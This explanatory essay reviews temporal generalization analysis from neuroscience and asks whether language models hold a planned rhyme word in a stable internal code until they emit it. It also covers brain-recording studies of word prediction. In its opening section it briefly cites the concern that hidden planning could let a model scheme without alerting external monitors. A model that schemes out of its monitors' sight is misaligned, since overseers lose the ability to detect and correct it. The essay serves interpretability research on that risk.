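# Temporal generalization tests for planning in language models: does the representation of a future token persist until the token is produced?

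## The question, and how a language model produces a word

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one piece at a time. For each piece, the model runs one computation over everything written so far and outputs a probability for every piece that could come next. A sampling program picks one and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again. When a line of rhymed verse makes sense and also ends on the right sound, it looks as if the writer picked the last word first. Such planning might be surprising in a language model, because the training objective scores each prediction only against the piece that actually came next.

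The standard example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". The model, taking the most likely piece at every step, wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that internal components that stand for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. This leaves open whether the model represents "rabbit" in the same way at the line break and when it produces the word, and whether it represents the word at all in between. Neuroscientists study similar questions with temporal generalization, in which they train a decoder on activity from one moment and apply it to activity from another.

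Researchers care about this partly because nobody can see an unwritten plan by reading a model's text. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that such planning could let a model scheme without alerting external monitors.

### Tokens, positions and layers

The pieces are tokens: words, fragments of words, punctuation marks, and special characters such as the line break. Each token in the text occupies a position. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, count positions from the line break that ends the first line, which gets the number 0, and their numbering is convenient here. If every word of the second line is a single token, the couplet runs like this:

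| Position | Token the model reads | Token the model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (line break) | His |
| 1 | His | hunger |
| 2 | hunger | was |
| 3 | was | like |
| 4 | like | a |
| 5 | a | starving |
| 6 | starving | rabbit |
| 7 | rabbit | (whatever follows) |

At every position the model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, which researchers call the residual stream. It starts as little more than the identity of the token at that position. The model then passes it through a stack of layers, and each layer reads the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. After $\ell$ layers the stream at position $i$ is

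$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(a_i^{(k)} + m_i^{(k)}\right),$$

where $a_i^{(k)}$ is the contribution of attention in layer $k$ and $m_i^{(k)}$ that of the feed-forward network, the layer's other main part. For a sense of scale, the model Gaperon, the subject of *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers.

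The feed-forward network works on one position at a time, while attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head reads the streams at its own position and all earlier ones, but no later ones (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). The head makes a query vector from the current stream and compares it with a key vector from each position it reads. It then brings in a mixture of a third set of vectors, the values, giving most weight to the positions whose keys best match the query.

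Because no position can attend to later ones, the vectors at the line break never change once the model has computed them. They are the same when the model reaches "starving" as they were before it wrote "His", and software normally stores the keys and values to avoid computing them again. Information at the line break (position 0) is therefore still available at position 6, even if positions 1 to 5 do not contain it. Training can favour storing information early in this way, because a computation that helps attention several words later lowers the error on that later word, even if it does nothing for the next one. However, a head in layer 20 reads earlier positions as they stood after layer 19, so information computed only in the last few layers at the line break can reach only the last few layers at later positions.

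The last step turns the stream into a prediction. A fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies the final stream (after a rescaling) by this matrix, which gives every token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(\text{next token} \mid \text{text up to position } i) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\, h_i^{(L)}\right),$$

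with $L$ the number of layers. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains, the probability of a whole text is then the product of these step-by-step probabilities. A token scores highly when the final stream points in much the same direction as that token's row.

### The emission step

The emission step for a word is the computation that outputs it. For "rabbit", this computation happens at position 6, where the model has just read "starving". Position 7, where "rabbit" appears in the text, is easy to mistake for the emission step. The stream at position 7 starts from the identity of "rabbit" because the model has just read the word back in, and the computation there concerns whatever comes next. A researcher who finds "rabbit" at position 7 has found a word the model read, and would find it even if a person had typed it.

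A model can represent a word in two ways near the point where the word appears. It has an output code for a word it is about to produce and an input code for a word it has just received as input. The two codes may not resemble each other, so a comparison between an early representation and production has to use the output code at position 6. In this couplet, the early representation comes from the line break, which is a planning position, meaning a position where the model may already represent a future word. The cue is the text that constrains the choice of word, here "grab it".

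A position can also hold information beyond its own next token. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, another Anthropic study, the experimenters told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about an old painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", they read the stream with a tool that lists the words a vector tends, on average, to make the model say now or later. The top entry was "orange" in a range of middle layers, and "edly", the fragment due next, in the final layers. The example involves an explicit instruction and no planned word, so it is not evidence of planning, but it shows why the layer matters as much as the position. A representation of "rabbit" could be in the middle layers at the line break while the last layers produce "His".

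### Four claims about the future word

Researchers usually look for such a representation with a linear probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations without changing the model. Ma and Rui's version takes the stream $h$ at one layer and one position and computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, where $W$ and $b$ are learned from examples. They collect many couplets, record the stream at the line break in each, and train the probe to predict the rhyme word that the model went on to write. The formula is almost the same as the one for the unembedding, because the unembedding is in effect a probe built into the model and trained to predict the next token from the last layer. Finding "rabbit" in the last layer at the emission step is therefore expected.

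With a probe in hand it becomes possible to separate four claims that discussions of planning often run together.

The weakest claim is that a probe at the line break predicts "rabbit" more often than a guesser could without access to the model. This doesn't show that the model plans. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its tokens far ahead, but nobody would say that it plans. In the couplet, the line break comes just after "grab it", attention can copy the sound of those words forward, and few words both rhyme with them and go with a carrot. A probe could learn to guess "rabbit" from the rhyme and the carrot before the model has combined them. Ma and Rui raise this possibility about their own probes.

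The problem is worse when the model always takes its most likely token. The prompt then determines the entire second line, so a sufficiently powerful decoder could work out "rabbit" from the prompt alone. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, therefore argues that the aim cannot be to find information in the activations that the input lacks. Researchers can only hope to learn how the model has organised the information and whether it uses it. A linear probe helps because it cannot do much computation of its own, but it does not eliminate the problem.

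A narrower claim is that the line break and the emission step share a code. To test this, we can check whether the probe trained at position 0, with the same $W$ and $b$, still picks out "rabbit" at position 6. Two accurate probes, each trained at its own position, would not show this, because they might be reading different directions in the stream. The model's structure also gives a reason to doubt that the codes fully match. If the final stream at the line break pointed strongly along the unembedding's row for "rabbit", the model would output "rabbit" there instead of "His". An early representation must therefore be weak, lie along directions that the unembedding ignores, or fade before the last layer. Lindsey and colleagues do describe separate components at the end of the line that promote saying "rabbit". The two positions could still share a code in the middle layers, so a test would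 have to examine those layers.

Persistence is the claim that the same code is present at every position from the line break (position 0) through "starving" (position 6). The alternative is retrieval, in which attention at position 6 reads what the model stored at position 0. Retrieval could leave matching codes at those two positions without that code appearing at the positions in between. A model might also attend directly to "grab it" when it has to produce the rhyme, without using anything stored at the line break.

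A further claim is that the model uses the early representation, so that changing it would change the word at the end of the line. Probes cannot establish this. Probing is correlational, as the glossary of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes, and probes sometimes pick up information that plays no part in a model's output. Ma and Rui therefore require an intervention before they call a position a "causally active planning site". They replace the position's activation with one from a run leading to a different rhyme, and check whether the line now ends on that rhyme.

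Some of these claims imply others. Persistence, defined this way, implies a shared code, and a shared code that a probe can detect implies early decodability. Use is independent of the other three. A model could use an early representation without carrying it along the line, or carry one along the whole line without using it. It could also use a representation that every probe so far has missed, since, as Sion stresses, a failed probe shows only that this particular probe detected nothing, not that nothing was there.

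### Planning and improvisation

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, use the same couplet to distinguish two ways a model can arrive at a rhyme. A model that plans selects "rabbit" in advance and writes the words before it so that the line can end with it. A model that improvises selects a rhyming word only when it reaches the final position.

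Improvising can produce a fitting rhyme because, at position 6, the model can attend to all the text so far. "Carrot" and "starving" favour a hungry animal, "grab it" calls for a rhyme, and "rabbit" satisfies both. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the researchers expected to find improvisation. They had set out to show that the model did not plan, and had pictured two parallel paths, one for meaning and one for rhyme, meeting at the end of the line. Improvising fails when the earlier words leave no rhyme that fits. "His hunger was like a starving" happens to leave room for one, but many other openings would not.

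A reader cannot tell from a successful rhyme which strategy produced it. Given the same first line, Google's much smaller model Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes, but Nainani and colleagues found no sign that the model had planned the rhyme.

For Hanna and Ameisen, planning in the full sense requires both forward and backward planning. Forward planning means that an early representation causes a particular later token. Backward planning means that the representation also shapes the words in between to suit that token, as when a coming "rabbit" favours "like a starving" over some other build-up. They illustrate the difference with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as early as "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from producing "Austin" later. But "is" would have come next whatever the capital was called,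 so the representation of "Austin" did not shape it. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) also treats forward and backward planning as two stages of one mechanism.

Neither of these accounts requires the early representation to use the same code as the step that outputs the word. A model could settle on "rabbit" at the line break in one code, retrieve it whenever a word in between depends on it, and convert it into another code for output at "starving". This would count as planning under both definitions. The criterion of Nainani and colleagues is stricter, perhaps more than they intend. They search for early components whose direction, put through the unembedding, already ranks the future word among the top tokens, and only then test whether suppressing those components changes the line. A plan in a code unlike the output code would fail at the first step, however much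 the model relied on it. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) acknowledges a similar limitation in his own search, which also picks out components by the words they promote. Nainani and colleagues' conclusion about Gemma-2-2B is therefore firmer for plans that resemble the output code than for plans in general, and whether early and late codes resemble each other has to be measured.

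## How the temporal generalization test works

Brain researchers have long had to work out whether brain activity represents information in the same way at two different moments. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) records magnetic fields just outside the head, both with dozens or hundreds of sensors and at intervals of a few milliseconds. A researcher can train a separate classifier on the sensor readings from each moment and plot how well each one distinguishes, say, a rare sound from a common one. The curve shows when brain activity carries the information, but not whether it carries it in the same way throughout or in a different way every few milliseconds. King and Dehaene (2014), in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, proposed testing each classifier on the readings from every other moment as well. A few groups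 had already done this, but King and Dehaene made it a systematic method and catalogued the patterns it can produce.

### Building the matrix

The method needs many trials, each belonging to one of two conditions, A or B. Write $x_n(t)$ for the list of sensor readings on trial $n$ at time $t$. The procedure is then:

1. Set aside some of the trials, for example a tenth, for testing.
2. At each time $t$, fit a linear classifier to the remaining trials, using only the readings from that time. This gives a list of weights $w(t)$, one per sensor.
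3. Apply $w(t)$, unchanged, to the test trials at every time $t'$. Each trial gets the score $w(t)\cdot x_n(t')$.
4. Measure how well these scores separate A from B, and enter the result in row $t$, column $t'$ of a table.
5. Repeat with other trials set aside until every trial has served as a test trial, and average.

This table is called the temporal generalization matrix. Its diagonal holds the scores of classifiers tested at the time they were trained on (diagonal decoding), and the other cells hold the scores of those tested at a different time (off-diagonal decoding). Each row shows when the code found at one moment is present.

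Classifiers need separate test trials off the diagonal too, where the training and test times differ. Brain signals and their noise are autocorrelated, which means that they are similar at nearby times. A classifier trained at 100 milliseconds can therefore fit the noise in its training trials, and similar noise will still be present in those trials at 120 milliseconds. King, Gramfort and colleagues (2014) point out in *Two Distinct Dynamic Modes Subtend the Detection of Unexpected Sounds* that the classifier would then seem to generalize even if the signal held no information about the condition, so they never tested a classifier, at any time, on a trial it had been fitted to.

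The tutorial *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016) shows that, without this precaution, classifiers can appear to detect a picture before it is on the screen. It also recommends holding out whole items when a category contains many of them. If the same picture of a car is in both the training and test trials, a classifier meant to separate animals from objects can score well by recognising that car.

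The classifier, like a probe, should be simple. King and Dehaene warn that a very powerful nonlinear classifier could extract even abstract information from the primary visual cortex, where the brain has done little to make that information explicit.

### The score, and what happens when a code turns

King and Dehaene prefer to score each cell with the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots correct detections against false alarms, and the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen A trial gets a higher score than a randomly chosen B trial. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance.

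A small example shows how the AUC responds to a change of code. Suppose that at the training time the two conditions differ along a single axis, with a mean of +1 for A and −1 for B, and that there is noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best linear classifier simply reads off the position along this axis. By the time of the test, the code has turned by an angle $\theta$. The conditions are as far apart as before, but along a different axis, and only the part of the difference that still lies along the old axis affects the old classifier. Its mean scores are now $+\cos\theta$ and $-\cos\theta$. The difference between a random A score and a random B score therefore has mean $2\cos\theta$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, and

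$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2}\,\cos\theta\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Angle between the codes | AUC of the old classifier | AUC of a classifier retrained at the test time |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 60° | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 80° | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.92 |
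| 180° | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The last column shows why decoding at each time separately cannot detect a change of code. In the middle column, at 80°, the two codes have very little in common, yet with enough trials a score of 0.60 would be significantly above chance. Significant generalization therefore shows only some overlap, and *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events* takes it to mean that two patterns of activity are "partially similar". To claim that the code is the same, a researcher has to compare the off-diagonal score with the diagonal ones.

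Even this comparison can mislead when the conditions are very easy to tell apart, because the AUC is then so close to its maximum of 1 that a large change in the code barely lowers it. With means of +3 and −3 in the same example, the AUC is above 0.99 when the code has not moved and still 0.98 after the code has rotated by 60°.

The example also shows why percent correct is a poor measure off the diagonal. It depends on a cut-off between A and B, and a cut-off that suits one moment may not suit another. Suppose the code stays the same but all readings drift up by 3 along the axis. Nearly every trial is then on the A side of the old cut-off, and accuracy falls to 51%. The AUC stays at 0.92 because the A trials still score higher than the B trials by as much as before.

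### Weak signals and lopsided matrices

A low off-diagonal score can mean that the code has weakened rather than turned. If the means at the test time are $+s$ and $-s$ instead of +1 and −1, the formula becomes $\Phi(\sqrt{2}\,s\cos\theta)$. Halving the signal without turning it gives 0.76, the same score as a 60° turn at full strength. The diagonal score distinguishes the two cases, because a classifier retrained at the test time would score 0.92 on the turned code but at most 0.76 on the weakened one.

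Degutis, Weber and colleagues (2025) applied this check in *Neural dynamics of visual working memory representation during sensory distraction*, which analysed brain scans of people holding the orientation of a striped pattern in memory. They counted the code as changed between two times only if the off-diagonal score was significantly below both of the matching diagonal scores. In the example, the 60° turn meets this condition because its off-diagonal score of 0.76 is below both diagonal scores, which are 0.92. The weakened signal doesn't, because its off-diagonal score, also 0.76, is no lower than the diagonal score at the weak moment. Degutis and colleagues also simulated data with different amounts of noise at training and test, and the noise alone never produced cells that met their rule.

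Differences in signal strength over time can also make the matrix asymmetric, so that training at one time and testing at another gives a different score from doing the reverse. King and Dehaene simulated a slowly growing response and found that classifiers trained on the strong, late signal and tested on the weak, early signal did better than those trained early and tested late. The usual explanation is that a classifier trained on noisy data finds the axis less accurately. Consistent with this, accuracy in the simulations of Degutis and colleagues depended more on the training data than on the test data.

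However, a difference in signal strength can also produce the opposite asymmetry. If both classifiers in the worked example found the axis exactly, the one trained at half strength and tested at full strength would score 0.92, while the one trained at full strength and tested at half strength would score only 0.76. To get the asymmetry King and Dehaene describe, the classifier trained on the weak signal would have to miss the axis by more than 60°, which could easily happen with hundreds of sensors and few trials. Still, the direction of an asymmetry doesn't reliably show which moment had the stronger signal, so it is safer to look at the diagonal.

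### Seven patterns

King and Dehaene simulated seven kinds of activity to show what a matrix can reveal. Each simulation uses one or more generators. Each generator stands for a brain region and has its own pattern across the sensors.

| Pattern | What the generators do | What the matrix looks like | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Three are active briefly, at well-separated times | Three patches on the diagonal | Brief stages with different codes and gaps between them |
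| Sustained | One stays active | A filled square | One code, held throughout |
| Chain | Many are active, one after another | A narrow band along the diagonal | Information that moves from code to code |
| Reactivated | One comes back at a later time | Extra patches away from the diagonal | An earlier code that returns |
| Oscillating | One reverses its sign | Patches above and below chance | One axis, with A and B changing sides |
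| Ramping | One slowly grows stronger | A slightly lopsided square | One code that gains strength |
| Jittered | Onset varies from trial to trial | Blurring along both rows and columns | Variable timing, which can make a brief code look long-lived |

The sustained, chain and reactivated patterns look the same on the diagonal. In simulations, King and colleagues produced a chain by switching on ten generators in turn for six time samples each, and sustained activity by keeping a single generator on for sixty samples. In both cases a generator is active throughout the sixty samples, so a classifier trained separately at each sample can always detect a signal.

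The matrices below show the three patterns for three moments, using the numbers from the worked example. Each cell lists the AUCs for early, middle and late tests. Different codes are at right angles to each other.

| Classifier trained | Sustained | Chain | Reactivated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.92, 0.92, 0.92 | 0.92, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.92, 0.50, 0.92 |
| Middle | 0.92, 0.92, 0.92 | 0.50, 0.92, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.92, 0.50 |
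| Late | 0.92, 0.92, 0.92 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.92 | 0.92, 0.50, 0.92 |

The diagonal is 0.92, 0.92, 0.92 in all three cases. In the reactivated case, something else must carry the information in the middle, or the diagonal would drop there. For the rhyming couplet, persistence would produce the sustained pattern from the line break to "starving", and retrieval could produce the reactivated one.

### Two kinds of surprise

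King and colleagues tested the method on real recordings from nine volunteers, who heard sequences of five sounds in an MEG scanner. In some sequences all five sounds were the same, and in others the fifth was different. One of the two types made up 80% of each block of trials, so the other was unexpected. This separates an unexpected sequence from an odd final sound, because five identical sounds are unexpected in a block where most sequences end on a different sound.

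Classifiers could tell an odd final sound from a repeated one for about 400 milliseconds, but each classifier worked for only about 100 milliseconds on average. Successful decoding therefore formed a diagonal band in the matrix, as in the simulated chain. For odd sequences, decoding succeeded from about 125 milliseconds after the last sound until the recording ended at 700 milliseconds. Most of these classifiers did about equally well whenever they were tested, so successful decoding filled a nearly square region of the matrix. King and colleagues had predicted both results because they expected an odd sound to set off an error signal that passes through a series of brain areas, and an odd sequence to engage working memory, which holds a pattern steady. The matrices fit this account, but a changing pattern across the sensors does not by itself identify the brain areas involved.

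Comparing how long one code lasts (here, 100 milliseconds) with how long the information lasts (400 milliseconds) is a useful way to summarize any temporal generalization matrix. *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order* uses the same comparison to measure how quickly the code changes.

The odd-sound matrix also contained scores well below chance. A classifier trained at 114 milliseconds had an AUC of 0.71 at that time and 0.34 at 200 milliseconds. If it had lost the signal, it would have scored around 0.5. Instead, it tended to rank the trials in reverse order, which requires a pattern that is still related to the original one. In the rotation example, any angle above 90° has this effect, and at 180° swapping the old classifier's labels would fully restore its performance.

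King and colleagues checked whether the brain pattern had simply changed sign. If it had, the signal would have passed through zero, and diagonal decoding would have dropped to chance between the two times. Decoding stayed above chance throughout, and the reversed score was weaker than the original, so they concluded that the reversal was only partial and that a different pattern had also appeared. They could not determine the physiological cause of the reversal. A region might first become active and then be inhibited, or current might flow through it in one direction and then the other.

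Researchers can also train the classifiers in one condition and test them in another. In King and Dehaene's simulations of this variant, for example, when a stage of processing happens earlier in the second condition, the high scores shift off the diagonal by the difference in time. A comparison at matching times can therefore miss a code that the two conditions share.

### A precedent in a recurrent language model

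*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) brought the test to language models by applying it to an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that was common in language modeling before transformers replaced it. An LSTM reads one word at a time and updates an internal state of fixed size, which is all it keeps of the text so far. The network in this study had two layers of 650 units, and the matrices come from the memory cell of the upper layer, the part of the state meant to hold information over longer stretches.

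Giulianelli and colleagues wanted to know how the network keeps track of whether a subject is singular or plural until it reaches the verb. From an annotated Wikipedia corpus, they selected sentences with the subject at step 0, a noun of the opposite number at step 3, and the verb at step 6. The noun at step 3 is called an attractor because it can lead a model to produce the wrong verb form. For example, in "The keys to the cabinet over there are …", "keys" is at step 0, "cabinet" is at step 3, and "are" is at step 6.

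Giulianelli and colleagues first trained classifiers on all the words of a sentence together. These classifiers identified grammatical number most accurately near the subject and the verb, and less accurately in between. Yet the network usually chose the right verb form, so it must have kept the information. Giulianelli and colleagues suspected that it encoded the number differently between the subject and the verb. They therefore trained a separate classifier at each step and tested each one at every step. They put the results in two matrices, one for sentences where the network gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong form, and one for sentences where it did the reverse. The scores are accuracies, with chance at 50%, so the cut-off problem described above can affect them.

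For correct sentences, accuracy was mostly high on the diagonal, where classifiers were trained and tested at the same step. Classifiers trained at steps 1 to 5 worked about equally well throughout that range, with a slight dip at the attractor, and the one from step 4 generalized best. Generalization was poor between these steps and either step 0 or step 6. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that the network has at least two codes for number: a short-lived "surface" code at and around the subject, and a longer-lasting "deep" code for the words that follow.

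The comparison with the couplet depends on the step at which the network produces the verb. That is step 5, which belongs to the stable stretch, because by step 6 the network has already read the verb. In the sentences the network got right, the number code that formed just after the subject was therefore still in place when the network predicted "is" or "are". The mismatch at step 6 arose only after the verb was fed back in as input.

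In the matrix for incorrect sentences, accuracy was already lower at steps 0 and 1, before any attractor had appeared, which suggests that part of the problem was how the network encoded the subject. After the attractor, at steps 4 and 5, accuracy fell below chance. Giulianelli and colleagues interpret this as a loss of information, but it could equally mean that the state now held the wrong number. The attractor always has the opposite number to the subject, so a network that had switched to the attractor's number would score below chance and then assign the wrong verb a higher probability. Which interpretation is right depends on how far below 50% the scores were and how many sentences they were based on. In the first experiment, the test sets had only about 50 to 100 sentences each.

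They then checked whether the network uses the information the classifiers detect. They stopped it just after the subject, adjusted its state to move the classifiers' outputs slightly towards the correct number, and let it continue. On a standard test of agreement, the share of correct choices rose from 78.1% to 85.4% for ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% for grammatical nonsense made by swapping in random words. The first gain is less impressive than it looks, because it amounts to three of only 41 sentences. The second was 18 of 369. The improvement is evidence that the early representation of number affects the verb several words later, which the matrix alone could not have shown. The adjustment relied on knowing the right answer, so it is not a way to improve the network's grammar.

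Later work has applied the same idea across the layers of a network instead of across time. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026) trains one classifier on pooled layers 20 to 31 of a transformer and tests it on each layer from 0 to 19.

The LSTM study is the closest precedent for a test of planned words, but it leaves open the main question about transformers. Its classifiers decoded a single grammatical feature of a word the network had already seen, whereas a planned rhyme is one word out of thousands and has not yet appeared. More importantly, an LSTM cannot look back at its earlier states. If the grammatical number of "keys" were missing from its state at any step before the verb, the network could not recover it, so it had to carry that information in some code through every word in between. A transformer can store "rabbit" at the line break and retrieve it six positions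 later.

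## Recordings of people listening to speech: prediction or correlation?

People listening to a story can often guess the next word. Neuroscientists want to know whether the brain represents that word before it arrives, in the same code it uses afterwards. They call this pre-activation. A listener hears the word instead of producing it, so the later code is an input code, unlike the output code that matters for the rhyming couplet. In both cases, it is hard to tell a prediction from a correlation between words.

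### Brain activity before a word

Much of the recent debate goes back to *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022), which reports recordings of brain activity from nine people with epilepsy as they listened to a 30-minute podcast. The recordings came from electrodes placed on the surface of the brain for medical reasons (electrocorticography, or ECoG). Other volunteers read the transcript and guessed each word before seeing it. They were right 28% of the time on average, and they did best on the words to which the language model GPT-2 gave a high probability (the correlation was 0.79).

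Goldstein and colleagues then reversed the usual decoding analysis by fitting encoding models, which predict brain activity from a word's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word. They fitted a separate linear model for each electrode at each of 161 times, from two seconds before the word's onset to two seconds after it. They scored each model by the correlation between predicted and actual activity for words left out of the fitting.

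GloVe embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it, predicted brain activity from 800 ms before the word's onset. Even arbitrary vectors, made of random numbers that stayed the same whenever a word recurred, predicted activity before onset. GPT-2 embeddings predicted it earlier than GloVe embeddings did. The main text gives 4 seconds before onset, but the methods section describes a two-second window, and later papers usually give two seconds.

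A match between GPT-2's embeddings and brain activity from before a word is heard doesn't by itself show that the brain is predicting the word. Goldstein and colleagues took each word's vector from the token before it, at the step where GPT-2 predicts the word (its emission step). GPT-2 computed this vector entirely from earlier words, which the patients had already heard, so it could match brain activity that reflected those words. The researchers acknowledge that both context and prediction contribute to the match. GloVe's vectors ignore context, so they give a cleaner test of prediction.

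Goldstein and colleagues had two further reasons to interpret these results as prediction. Encoding before onset was better for words among GPT-2's top five guesses than for the other 38% of words. When GPT-2 guessed wrong, brain activity before onset matched the guessed word, and activity after onset matched the word the patients heard.

### Systems that cannot predict

Words in natural speech depend on one another. "Tree" often follows "pine", and "goes" often follows "he". Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, point out that these stimulus dependencies allow a regression to infer earlier words from a later one. Brain activity just before "tree" includes the response to "pine". A regression could therefore predict some of that activity from the embedding of "tree" even if the brain had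 predicted nothing.

To see how large the effect might be, describe each word by a single number. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the numbers of neighbouring words, and $r$ the correlation between a word's number and the brain's response to that word. If nothing else links the second word to the response to the first, then

$$\mathrm{corr}(\text{second word's number},\ \text{response to first word}) = \rho\, r.$$

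The correlation is 0.06 when $\rho = 0.4$ and $r = 0.15$, which is about the best score for one of the listeners in Schönmann and colleagues' study. A researcher who fitted an encoding model would find a weaker copy of the response to the earlier word and could mistake it for an early trace of the later word.

Schönmann and colleagues tested this explanation on what they call passive control systems, which contain information about the words but cannot predict anything. In one, they replaced the brain signal at each moment with the embedding of the word the listener was hearing. In another, they replaced it with the sound of that word, summarized by its overall loudness and its energy in eight frequency bands. They compared these systems with two public sets of MEG recordings, one of three people who each listened to about ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories and one of 27 people who listened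 to an hour of computer-generated speech.

| What the upcoming word's embedding has to predict | Works before onset? | Works better for predictable words? |
|---|---|---|
| Brain activity, Sherlock Holmes | Yes | Yes |
| Sound, Sherlock Holmes | Yes | Yes |
| Brain activity, computer-generated speech | Yes | Not reliably |
| Sound, computer-generated speech | Yes | No |
| Sound, the podcast used by Goldstein and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
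| GloVe embeddings of the words before it | Yes | Yes |

Both signs of prediction therefore appear where no prediction is possible. In the computer-generated speech, the advantage for predictable words was missing from both the sound and the brain activity, as expected if the brain activity reflected the sound. That comparison is imperfect, however, because the researchers had far less data per listener and their measure of the sound included the silences between words.

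Goldstein and colleagues had anticipated the objection and tried to remove the dependencies. In one check, they used arbitrary vectors, which encode only a word's identity, and discarded repeated pairs of neighbouring words. They reasoned that a regression could then no longer learn which words go together. Schönmann and colleagues repeated this check on the Sherlock Holmes stories, which cut the data from 85,719 words to 43,670. The arbitrary vectors still predicted the sound before a word's onset.

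They also tried a more thorough correction, which subtracts from each embedding everything that a linear regression can predict from the embedding of the preceding word. The corrected embeddings no longer predicted earlier embeddings, but they still predicted earlier sounds. For natural speech, they again did so better when the word was predictable. The correction removes the linear relationship between the two embeddings, but each word can still be identified from its corrected embedding. Because the sound of a word is not a simple linear function of its embedding, a new regression can learn which sounds tend to come before which words.

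The result about wrong guesses, which Schönmann and colleagues did not test, looks harder to explain in this way, but the explanation could still apply. GPT-2 bases its guesses on the preceding words, so a guess is likely to be more closely related to those words than a surprising word is. A regression that exploits such relationships would do better with the guess than with the actual word before the word's onset, even if the brain predicted nothing. Repeating the comparison on the sound of the podcast would show whether this is enough to produce the effect.

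Autocorrelation is a further complication. Goldstein and colleagues chose the held-out words for their encoding models at random, so the neighbours of a held-out word, heard a fraction of a second earlier or later, were usually among the training words. Brain activity changes little over such short times, and GPT-2's embeddings of neighbouring words resemble one another. A model can therefore predict the activity for a held-out word better by treating the word like its neighbours. This can't fully explain encoding before word onset, because researchers who kept training and test words in separate stretches of the story have also found it.

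Schönmann and colleagues do not deny that listeners predict words, but they propose using the control systems as a benchmark, so that encoding before word onset would count as evidence of prediction only if it exceeded what the stimulus alone allows. Encoding in the MEG recordings did not exceed this benchmark, but the recordings are much noisier than the sound of the speech, so this is weak evidence against prediction. Encoding in ECoG recordings, which have a cleaner signal, might exceed it.

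Goldstein's group has kept next-word prediction in its account of how brains process language. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (2025) lists it among three principles that brains share with language models, and cites predictions before word onset as part of the evidence.

### Testing for a shared code

Even if early encoding did reflect prediction, it would not establish pre-activation, because a separate encoding model is fitted at each time point and each may rely on a different neural code. *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (Azizpour, Westner and colleagues, 2024) therefore applied temporal generalization to the MEG recordings of the same three Sherlock Holmes listeners (80,472 words) and the ECoG recordings from the podcast (4,708 words). Each word's embedding came from the eighth of 12 layers in a small version of GPT-2, at the position where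 the model had just read the word.

They first confirmed that these embeddings predicted brain activity up to a second before word onset. To deal with stimulus dependencies, they removed from each embedding whatever it shared with the embeddings of the eight preceding words, which cover about two seconds of speech. Early encoding remained largely unchanged. It was slightly weaker but still present when they discarded repeated word pairs.

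The two papers disagree about what this means, although they share an author, Jakub Szewczyk. Azizpour and colleagues conclude that similarity between neighbouring embeddings cannot account for the early encoding. Schönmann and colleagues argue that the early encoding's survival is uninformative, because encoding of the sound survives a similar correction. Schönmann and colleagues removed only one preceding word, so they did not test the eight-word version directly. But their reason for the correction's failure, that changing the embeddings leaves the dependencies in the speech intact, applies to both versions. Azizpour and colleagues themselves say that removing every such regularity from natural speech is difficult.

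The temporal generalization test asks for more than early encoding. Let $x$ be a word's embedding and $B_t$ the encoding model fitted to brain activity at time $t$. Each cell of the matrix is then

$$R(t,t') = \mathrm{corr}\big(B_t\,x,\; y(t')\big),$$

where $y(t')$ is the actual activity at time $t'$ and the correlation runs across held-out words. There were 151 times, from two seconds before onset to two seconds after, which gives a matrix of 151 by 151. Chance is 0 here, not 0.5 as with the AUC.

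High scores lay mostly along the diagonal. The model trained at about 300 ms after onset, when encoding was strongest, predicted earlier activity only in a narrow window just before the word began. Azizpour and colleagues estimate that this overlap accounts for at most about 400 ms of the early encoding. For the rest of the second before onset, the embeddings still predicted brain activity, but the code differed from the one at the peak.

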